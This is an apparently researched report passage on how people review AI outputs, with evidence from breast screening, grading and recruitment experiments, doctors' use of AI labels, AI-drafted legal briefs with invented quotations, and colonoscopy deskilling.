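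In MASAI, by contrast, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter. The Norwegian data offer some support for earlier detection. Among women with screen-detected cancer who had an earlier mammogram, 41.9% had already scored 10 at the previous round, compared with 9.1% of women without cancer. The next screening round should provide a better test. If AI mostly finds cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find, but finding overdiagnosed cancers would not reduce that number.

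### Using the system elsewhere

MASAI tested one AI product in one national programme. Sweden invites most eligible women every 18 months to two years, while the UK invites them every three years. A cancer missed in the UK therefore has longer to grow before the next scan and is more likely to become an interval cancer. In programmes where only one radiologist reads each scan, AI might still help that reader, but the 44% reduction in readings would disappear because there is no second reading to remove.

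Scores can also shift when the scanners or the patients differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system in the NHS. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI detected 54.1% of the cancers that appeared over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. In a MASAI-style programme, a downward shift would send fewer scans to two readers, so the workload figures would look better while more cancers went to a single reader.

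Software problems can also prevent the AI from reading scans. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, an IT error kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it did receive because they fell outside its criteria. A programme that had already cut staff to match the expected staff savings from AI would need radiologists for those scans at short notice. GEMINI still found 11 more cancers with AI support than the 106 found through routine screening.

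Denmark's national programme is an encouraging example of transfer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed. There is much less evidence from poorer regions. Sánchez searched for studies from Latin America that compared clinicians with and without AI, or measured how much they relied on it, and found none that met his criteria.

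Even within one clinic, the AI may change over time. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the next update may not be an improvement. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the Taib study, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a reliable system may overlook a change in its performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans representative of its own patients.

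## Grading and recruitment: how reviewers respond when the AI is wrong

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong. A breast screening programme learns this months or years later for some scans, and never for others. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammogram ratings, or by giving reviewers AI systems of known accuracy. The results of recent experiments of this kind with teachers, recruiters, office workers and doctors seem to conflict. In some, people accepted bad advice, while in others they discounted good advice.

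### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark in seconds. The suggested mark was always either too harsh, because the student had four correct answers, worth 8, or too lenient, because the student had only one, worth 2. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had.

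Each teacher then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured its distance from the fair mark, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
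| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

News reports give the gap as 22% larger under the AI label. That figure applies only to harsh marks and comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. For lenient marks, the interval is too wide to rule out a similar effect in either direction, but in a further test, the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

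The label seems to have mattered less than the suggested mark itself. Under either label, roughly half of the three-point error remained when the suggested mark was too harsh, and about 60% when it was too lenient. Some of the remaining error may be honest disagreement, because a teacher might weight the five answers unequally or dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much the suggested 5 influenced them. The comparison between labels avoids this problem because both groups marked the same work.

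To find out why harsh AI marks were left in place, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the source of the suggested mark on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers attribute 73% of the AI label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

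The ratings do not fit well with the explanation that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent than a colleague. They rated it as less able even when its mark was harsh, although by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. They also gave these ratings after marking, so some who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated its source kindly to be consistent. The evidence that teachers kept harsh AI marks more often is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

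On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, but Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The label's effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some confidence intervals overlap.

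### Recruiters and AI of different quality

The teachers knew nothing about how reliable the grading system was, but in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua told reviewers how reliable their AI was. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software job and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's mathematics.

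Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 résumés with feedback, then assessed 32 without feedback for a bonus of up to $20. The table's figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for those without it plus the paper's estimated effects.

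| AI system | Recruiters' accuracy | Score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per résumé | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 7.1 | 20 | |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 7.4 | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 7.2 | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 7.8 | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 60% longer on each résumé than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of sections they opened did not differ significantly. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse system outperformed those with the better one. The evidence for better performance is much weaker than the evidence for more time spent. On right-or-wrong decisions, the groups were one percentage point apart (p = 0.52). On the score that also counts recruiters'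 confidence, the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

Recruiters with the 85% system were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied every recommendation. They overrode about a quarter of the recommendations. The published averages imply that they caught about half of the system's errors and wrongly reversed about 22% of its correct answers. In 1,000 résumés, they would have left about 70 AI errors in place and introduced about 180 of their own. They spent less time, as Dell'Acqua's title suggests, but most of their mistakes came from rejecting correct recommendations.

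The same calculation for the 75% system gives a catch rate above 90% and wrong reversals of about 30%. Both sets of estimates are rough because they combine results from separate regressions with rounded accuracy figures. A catch rate above 90% is also surprisingly high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

### Why a better system can reduce effort

In Dell'Acqua's model, reduced effort is a sensible choice for the recruiter. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application costs C, which is less than a half. Checking always reveals the right answer, so it yields 1 − C. Suppose that after seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter thinks the applicant is good with probability P. Picking the more likely answer without checking yields P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore checks only when

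C < P < 1 − C

The AI's signal s lies between 0 and 1. It has density as^(a−1) for good applicants and a(1 − s)^(a−1) for weak ones, where a measures the AI's precision and a = 1 means pure noise. If half of all applicants are good, then

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

As a rises, P moves towards 0 or 1 and the recruiter checks fewer applications. With a checking cost of 0.1, these formulas give the following results.

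| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (noise) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |

Replacing a 75% accurate AI with an 85% accurate one makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter checks less and this lowers accuracy by more than the better AI raises it. The recruiter still benefits, since the time saved matters more to them than the extra errors. An employer that cares only about correct decisions is worse off.

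The model is weak because it assumes that checking always gives the right answer. Recruiters without AI were wrong on more than a quarter of the résumés. Dell'Acqua says that the tension between AI quality and effort would remain if checking were imperfect, which is true in principle. But when the AI is right more often than a careful recruiter, extra checking improves decisions only if the recruiter can tell when to trust their own reading over the AI's, and many of the recruiters apparently could not.

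Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes Dell'Acqua's paper as unpublished, and the HBS AI Institute's 2026 article cites it as a 2022 working paper. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people also put in less effort when the AI was confident. That experiment is not a replication of Dell'Acqua's, because it varied the AI's confidence from one statement to the next rather than the quality of the whole system.

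### Whether reviewers expect to answer for mistakes

Recruiters weigh both the effort of checking and what will happen to them if an error gets through. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz examined the second factor in six experiments with 1,370 participants.

In one experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and compared four AI-written social media posts with a client's instructions. Two posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop never closed. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that they only needed to do a basic check and could send the posts straight to the client.

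Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as deliberately neglecting to validate AI output. Each extra point of complacency was associated with 60–75% higher odds of accepting a wrong post, but not significantly associated with accepting a correct one. The same pattern appeared in two more experiments. In one of them, with 160 retail workers, years of experience made no significant difference to complacency.

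These results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the random assignment suggests. The analysis uses participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt, and in the marketing experiment the instructions raised that rating only from 5.6 to 6.1. Felt accountability had no significant link with accepting wrong output in any of the three experiments once the analysis allowed for complacency. Complacency was also self-reported. Participants had no history with the AI, so their complacency cannot have come from seeing it be right many times, which is how complacency is supposed to develop in routine work.

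Le and Kunz then varied the working conditions. Participants handled a customer's refund request using an AI report that left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and participants also had several other urgent tasks. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks.

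Complacency reduced participants' willingness to check AI output more when their work depended on their colleagues' work than when they worked independently. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams assume somebody else will check. In the last experiment, complacent participants were less inclined to accept wrong output when they were responsible for the result than when they were responsible for following a procedure. Le and Kunz argue that people responsible only for the procedure can mistake completing the required steps for checking the answer.

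### Doctors who followed a useless label

Reviewers can check a social media post against the client's instructions, but they can discover errors in some other AI outputs only from what happens afterwards. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from those outcomes.

In two online experiments, 105 and 118 people who said they were practising doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but both groups recovered at the same rates. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

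| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |

When the drug worked, the label led to about five fewer recoveries among each doctor's 30 "low sensitivity" patients than among the other 30. The doctors chose to treat so many "high sensitivity" patients that each saw only about three untreated ones, too few to show how patients did without the drug. Their ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the recovery rate among treated patients, as if they had not subtracted the patients who would have recovered anyway.

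The average doctor saw about 11 "low sensitivity" patients who received the useless drug and 19 who did not. The two groups recovered at the same rate, but the average doctor still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47, so a shortage of evidence cannot explain the ratings.

The experiments do not show that doctors defer to AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from another source. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier study of anonymous internet users, found the same pattern with labels it did not describe as coming from AI. Doctors' attitudes towards AI also made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues add that clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually sensible. Because the disease was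 invented, the doctors also had no medical knowledge to check the labels against.

### Doctors who discounted good advice

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports that doctors gave AI less weight than a familiar test. In the survey experiment, 372 Danish primary care doctors assessed written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a result. Some read that the result came from an AI prediction, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, the usual quick urine test.

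The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick result. If a dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate of infection from 50% to 70%, the same result from the AI would move it to about 62%. Around a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing were similar to other doctors'.

Part of the difference could come from doctors trusting dipsticks too much, since the comparison is with a familiar test and not with an ideal reasoner. The doctors who did use the AI also made mistakes. They treated positive and negative results as equally strong evidence, although one can be stronger than the other. When they saw the AI's prediction together with a redundant result, they counted the same information twice, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. Overall, doctors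 prescribed more antibiotics with the AI, so their general scepticism did not prevent it from influencing treatment unnecessarily.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. A test can detect only over-reliance if all the advice is wrong, and only under-reliance if all of it is right. Someone who always gives the AI half the weight will look too trusting in the first kind of test and too sceptical in the second. Suppose a teacher's own mark is 8, the AI suggests 5, and the teacher settles on 6.5. That is over-reliance by 1.5 marks if the fair mark is 8, and under-reliance by the same amount if it is 5.

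| Experiment | Reviewers | Quality of the advice | Way to verify it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | Always wrong | List of correct answers | Left about half or more of the error |
| Dell'Acqua | Recruiters | 75%, 85% or over 99% right | Details in the résumé | Often rejected correct advice |
| Le and Kunz | Online participants, some in retail | Planted errors | Original instructions or facts | Checked less when they felt less accountable |
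| Vinas and colleagues | Doctors | Labels with no value | Outcomes of earlier patients | Followed the labels |
| Huang and colleagues | Doctors | As accurate as a dipstick | None beyond the case description | Discounted the AI |

The two experiments that changed only the label still had different results, but they compared AI with different things. Teachers gave a harsh AI mark more weight than a colleague's, while Danish doctors gave an AI prediction less weight than an established test. The same person might do both, trusting software over a colleague's judgment but a laboratory test over software. Only the grading experiment varied the direction of the error, so these studies don't show whether, for example, a recruiter would also defer to a harsh AI that rejects an applicant.

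Expertise was of limited help. Doctors followed useless labels much as lay people had. Experienced recruiters did slightly better than inexperienced ones with the 75%-accurate system, but gained less from the near-perfect one because they were more likely to override it. Professional knowledge helps reviewers catch a wrong answer only if it gives them something to check the answer against.

Being able to verify an answer did not ensure that reviewers corrected the AI's errors either. The teachers had the correct answers marked in front of them and still left much of the error in place. In the Los Angeles court trial, students who could open the cited evidence corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but their checklist required a decision on each point, whereas the teachers only had to enter a number and already had a suggested one.

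The stakes were low throughout. Each survey a teacher completed earned a €0.50 donation to charity, recruiters could earn a bonus of at most $20, and no real student, applicant or patient depended on the answers. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also make them less willing to overrule a system if overruling it would be harder to defend than following it.

### Months of routine review

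Each teacher marked one piece of work, and the recruiters' task took about an hour. Recruiters with the 75% system spent 12.5 seconds longer per résumé than those without AI on the first 16 scored résumés, but only 7.8 seconds longer on the last 16. Their accuracy advantage stayed at about three percentage points, so they may have become more efficient. An hour is too short to show whether the extra time would level off or disappear.

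What reviewers learn over months depends on which errors they find out about. Students may complain about an unfairly low mark but probably won't complain about a generous one, so a teacher could discover the AI's harsh errors but not its lenient ones. Recruiters eventually see how new hires perform, but learn nothing about the good applicants they rejected because of the AI's advice.

AI errors are also much rarer in routine work than in these experiments, where the AI was wrong at least 15% of the time in most conditions. At an error rate of 3%, a recruiter assessing 44 résumés would encounter one or two errors, too few to measure a catch rate. The recruiter would have to assess almost 1,700 résumés to encounter 50 errors, and by then would also have seen the AI be right more than 1,600 times.

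## Legal briefs with invented citations: what checking can and cannot find

In most of the cases so far, AI sorted or scored existing material, such as emails, mammograms and job applications. Checking a document written by a language model is a different task, because the model may have made parts of it up. Lawyers now use these models to draft briefs, the written arguments that parties file in court. A brief cites earlier court decisions to support its points. A model can invent a decision, or invent a quotation and attribute it to a real decision. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations.

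### A reply brief in the Fifth Circuit

On February 18, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 for a brief full of invented quotations. The court's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes what happened in detail.

Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and a credit reporting agency over a car finance account someone else had opened in his name. The trial court found that his lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had barely investigated the claims, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees. Jaffer appealed. Hersh, the firm's managing attorney, filed the reply brief and was the only lawyer to sign it. The appeals court concluded that AI had drafted a substantial portion, if not all, of the brief. The opinion mentions no other reviewer, so checking the draft was Hersh's job.

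The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations, 15 attributed to court decisions and one to the lender's own brief. They also listed five serious misstatements of law or fact, including a claim that the lender had never served a formal motion for sanctions, when it had. The court did not describe any of the cited decisions as invented. Elrod writes that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these errors are harder to recognise than fake cases.

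When the court demanded an explanation, Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". Asked which ones, she named four free databases and two products that use generative AI. The judges looked in the free databases for summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the false quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, a claim the court did not believe. When asked how she had verified the brief, she described no steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none. It added that a more forthcoming answer would probably have led to a lesser penalty.

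The firm did not lose its appeal over the errors. Six weeks earlier, the court had thrown out the order against Jaffer because he deserved a better chance to defend his investigation. Hersh could have caught the invented quotations by opening each decision and searching for the quoted words, which might have taken an hour.

### Wrong content and missing content

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies the distinction between wrong and missing content to AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can compare a fabricated case or a misquoted source with the record, but a controlling decision that the draft leaves out gives her nothing to compare. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work that the AI was supposed to do. (He calls the two kinds errors of commission and omission, terms that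 psychologists use for reviewers' own mistakes.)

One of the misstatements in Hersh's brief is an example of wrong content. The brief said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a certain type of sanction, but the court had affirmed it. A citation lookup would not catch the error because the case exists, and a quotation search would not catch it because the brief only described the outcome. Anyone who opened the decision would find the error within a few minutes, and two lawyers who checked would get the same answer.

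*ABA Techshow*, in ABA Journal, reports a warning that AI tools may supply case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. In an invented example based on that warning, a lawyer in El Paso asks a model to draft a brief on whether an employer can enforce a contract clause. The draft cites six decisions of the state appeals court in San Antonio, all of which exist, support the points they are cited for and remain good law. But last year the appeals court in El Paso, which the local trial judge has to follow, decided the opposite. The lawyer could verify every sentence of the draft and still lose because it omits the El Paso decision. To find that decision, she has to search the El Paso court's rulings on the question herself.

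Williams says that reviewing the output cannot solve this problem "even in principle", which is slightly too strong. A specialist might remember the El Paso decision. A citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision, might list the El Paso decision if it discusses one of the six San Antonio cases. These shortcuts work when somebody has already remembered or recorded the connection, but if they turn up nothing, the lawyer still doesn't know whether a contrary decision exists.

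The table below extends a list of mistakes and remedies from *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), published by the non-profit Free Law Project.

| Error in the draft | What finds it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | A citation lookup |
| Invented quotation from a real case | A search of the decision's text |
| Real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the decision |
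| Decision that a later court has overturned | A citator |
| Strong argument dropped from an earlier filing | A comparison with that filing, by someone who knows the case |
| Controlling decision left out | New research on the question |

Looking up a citation is the simplest check, but a failed lookup does not prove that the case is fake. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran the citations from a collection of filed briefs through Free Law Project's free lookup service. The service could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations, mostly ones that used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription databases. A lawyer who relies on the service would therefore need another way to check about one citation in ten.

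The lower rows of the table may matter more as models improve. Hicks describes how Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions courts had set aside.

### Why a sample cannot clear a brief

In document review, as in Schulte v. LinkedIn, lawyers can sample the AI's decisions to estimate how many are wrong. Suppose a lawyer tries the same thing on a brief with 40 citations, two of them invented, and checks ten at random. The chance that she sees neither fake is

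(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 56%

She would more likely than not approve the brief. Spot checks work better on a brief with many errors. If 16 of 40 quotations were false, a random check of five would find at least one of them about 94% of the time. A spot check can therefore show that a brief is bad, but not that it is sound. Checking all 40 quotations is also feasible, unlike reading all 200,000 documents in a collection.

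Courts tolerate some misses in document review, but Williams points out that a single fabricated citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate. Checking a sample of a brief's citations also cannot find a case that the brief should have cited but did not.

Williams says that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is one particular piece of writing, not a sample from a population. Statistics cannot show whether a given brief is sound, but they can help a lawyer decide how much checking to do. If a tool invents 1% of its citations, and the errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Knowing this would persuade most lawyers to check every citation. Williams himself wants researchers to measure error rates for each tool and task.

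### How often research tools are wrong

The figures lawyers quote most often come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. It tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real sources before answering, some of which vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. An earlier study found a rate of 58% or more for general-purpose models. These are shares of answers, not of citations, so they do not show how many citations in a brief will be fake.

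The products have changed since then, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) both still cite the 17–33% range. The later studies that Williams reviews do not repeat the measurement on newer versions of the commercial tools, so a lawyer choosing one of these tools has no current, independent error rate to go by.

A later paper, *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these results are weak evidence about its current ones, but they show that a lawyer can't assume an upgrade has fixed the problem.

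Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can check citations by planting errors in excerpts from briefs. According to Williams, the detector that found the most errors caught more than 80% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably found cases that did not exist and names that did not match, but not wrong page references or misdescribed decisions. AI checkers are therefore best at catching errors that a lookup would also catch, and a person still has to read the cases.

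Evidence from practice also suggests that tools built for lawyers still make errors, but it does not show how often. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the defender said, a tool might cite a real case but misstate what it says. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The links to sources in these tools make checking faster, as they did for the students in the Los Angeles court trial, but only if the lawyer opens them.

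### What Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

In 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) set a national baseline with Formal Opinion 512, which applies the ABA's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. As Williams summarises it, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and may draw on other people's expertise to do so. They must also verify its output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may verify less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Vaquill adds that lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on its use of AI.

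The opinion sets no minimum amount of checking. Williams objects that lawyers can't match their checking to a tool's weaknesses when nobody has measured those weaknesses. A lawyer who has often had good results using a tool to summarise short documents may not get equally good results when she asks it to draft arguments from long ones, and she has no data from which to tell in advance.

This objection is strong for missing content but weak for citations, because a lawyer does not need an error rate to know that she should open every case she cites. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools. He also discusses Withers v. City of Aberdeen (2026), in which a lawyer filed documents with hallucinations even though his firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much verification was enough, but the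 simpler explanation is that the lawyer did not follow it.

New York's model court rule, which individual judges may adopt, is narrower in one respect. It requires anyone who files a document to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". The hypothetical El Paso brief would meet the second requirement because everything in it is real.

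The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the text it generated. The court decided that existing duties of accuracy were enough. A certificate might remind a forgetful lawyer to check, but a lawyer willing to sign a brief without reading it could also sign a false certificate.

### Did review fail, or did nobody review?

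The best-known count of these filings is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases from around the world on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, according to his *AI Hallucination Cases*. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions he includes as a judgment call. Entries can record warnings as well as penalties.

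The number of cases may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more, or judges may be commenting less on a familiar problem. Charlotin finds many cases through referrals and searches, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

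Court orders about these filings often describe lawyers who did not check their citations. In Fletcher, the court concluded that the lawyer had verified nothing. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, a New York lawyer told the court that she manually cross-checks her citations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge called her claim to have done so for these briefs obviously false, because a manual check would have exposed the fakes at once. Some commentators nevertheless see such filings as evidence that human review does not work. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes one who wrote that fake cases and fabricated quotations "made it through a review process and into court filings".

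In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000, and the clerk's successful check became public only because of this later failure.

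The types of error also suggest that many people checked nothing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, which a lookup would usually expose. Invented cases are the easiest errors for judges to notice, so their share among all AI errors in briefs is probably lower. Most of the people in the database had no professional reviewer. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted on October 12, 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

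The count cannot give a catch rate, because a brief that someone corrects before filing never enters the database. Suppose each of the 587 entries involving lawyers represents one faulty draft that a lawyer checked and passed. The lawyers' catch rate would be 90% if they had caught another 5,283 faulty drafts before filing and 10% if they had caught only 65, but the database would be the same in both cases. The database also misses many failures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations probably go unspotted, that judges do not mention all those they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts and are hard to find. Williams adds that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how likely people are to catch its errors.

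These cases are therefore poor evidence about lawyers who read every decision they cite. They are much better evidence that people responsible for a check may not do it. The lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief is always supposed to review it, so in the residual error formula all of the AI's errors should reach a person, but by the court's account in Fletcher, none of them did.

As errors become subtler, judges may find it harder to tell a careless check from no check at all. A lawyer who looked up an invented case would not find it, so a fake citation is strong evidence that the lawyer never looked. But a lawyer who misdescribes a real decision may have read it too quickly, or may have misunderstood it without using AI.

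## Colonoscopy: doctors' skill after routine AI use

A lawyer who rarely does her own research may get worse at noticing what an AI-drafted brief leaves out, and one who starts work today may never get good at it. Bainbridge raised both problems for process plants in 1983. Studies of colonoscopy have since measured the loss of skill and, to a lesser extent, the failure to develop it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor steers the camera and searches alongside the software, so the AI doesn't make the first pass alone, but the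 doctor does check the areas it marks.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that randomly chose which days the software was on. The main analysis includes only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

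The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The missed growths may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, but doctors found only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, too few to rule out a sizeable change.

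Some press coverage confused the adenoma detection rates. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, gives 28.4% as the rate with AI, but that was the rate before the doctors started using AI. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, trials that compare the two kinds of day exaggerate how much AI helps. Before the software arrived, the doctors had done better than both the 25.3% they later reached on days with AI and the 22.4% on days without it. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had put the gain from AI at 8.1 percentage points.

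The same three numbers could also be explained without any loss of skill. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. The fall from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the data do not show which explanation is correct.

### Other explanations for the drop

The measured differences between the patients do not explain much of the six-point drop in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause the drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Men have more adenomas, so the larger number of men in the second period should have raised the rate.

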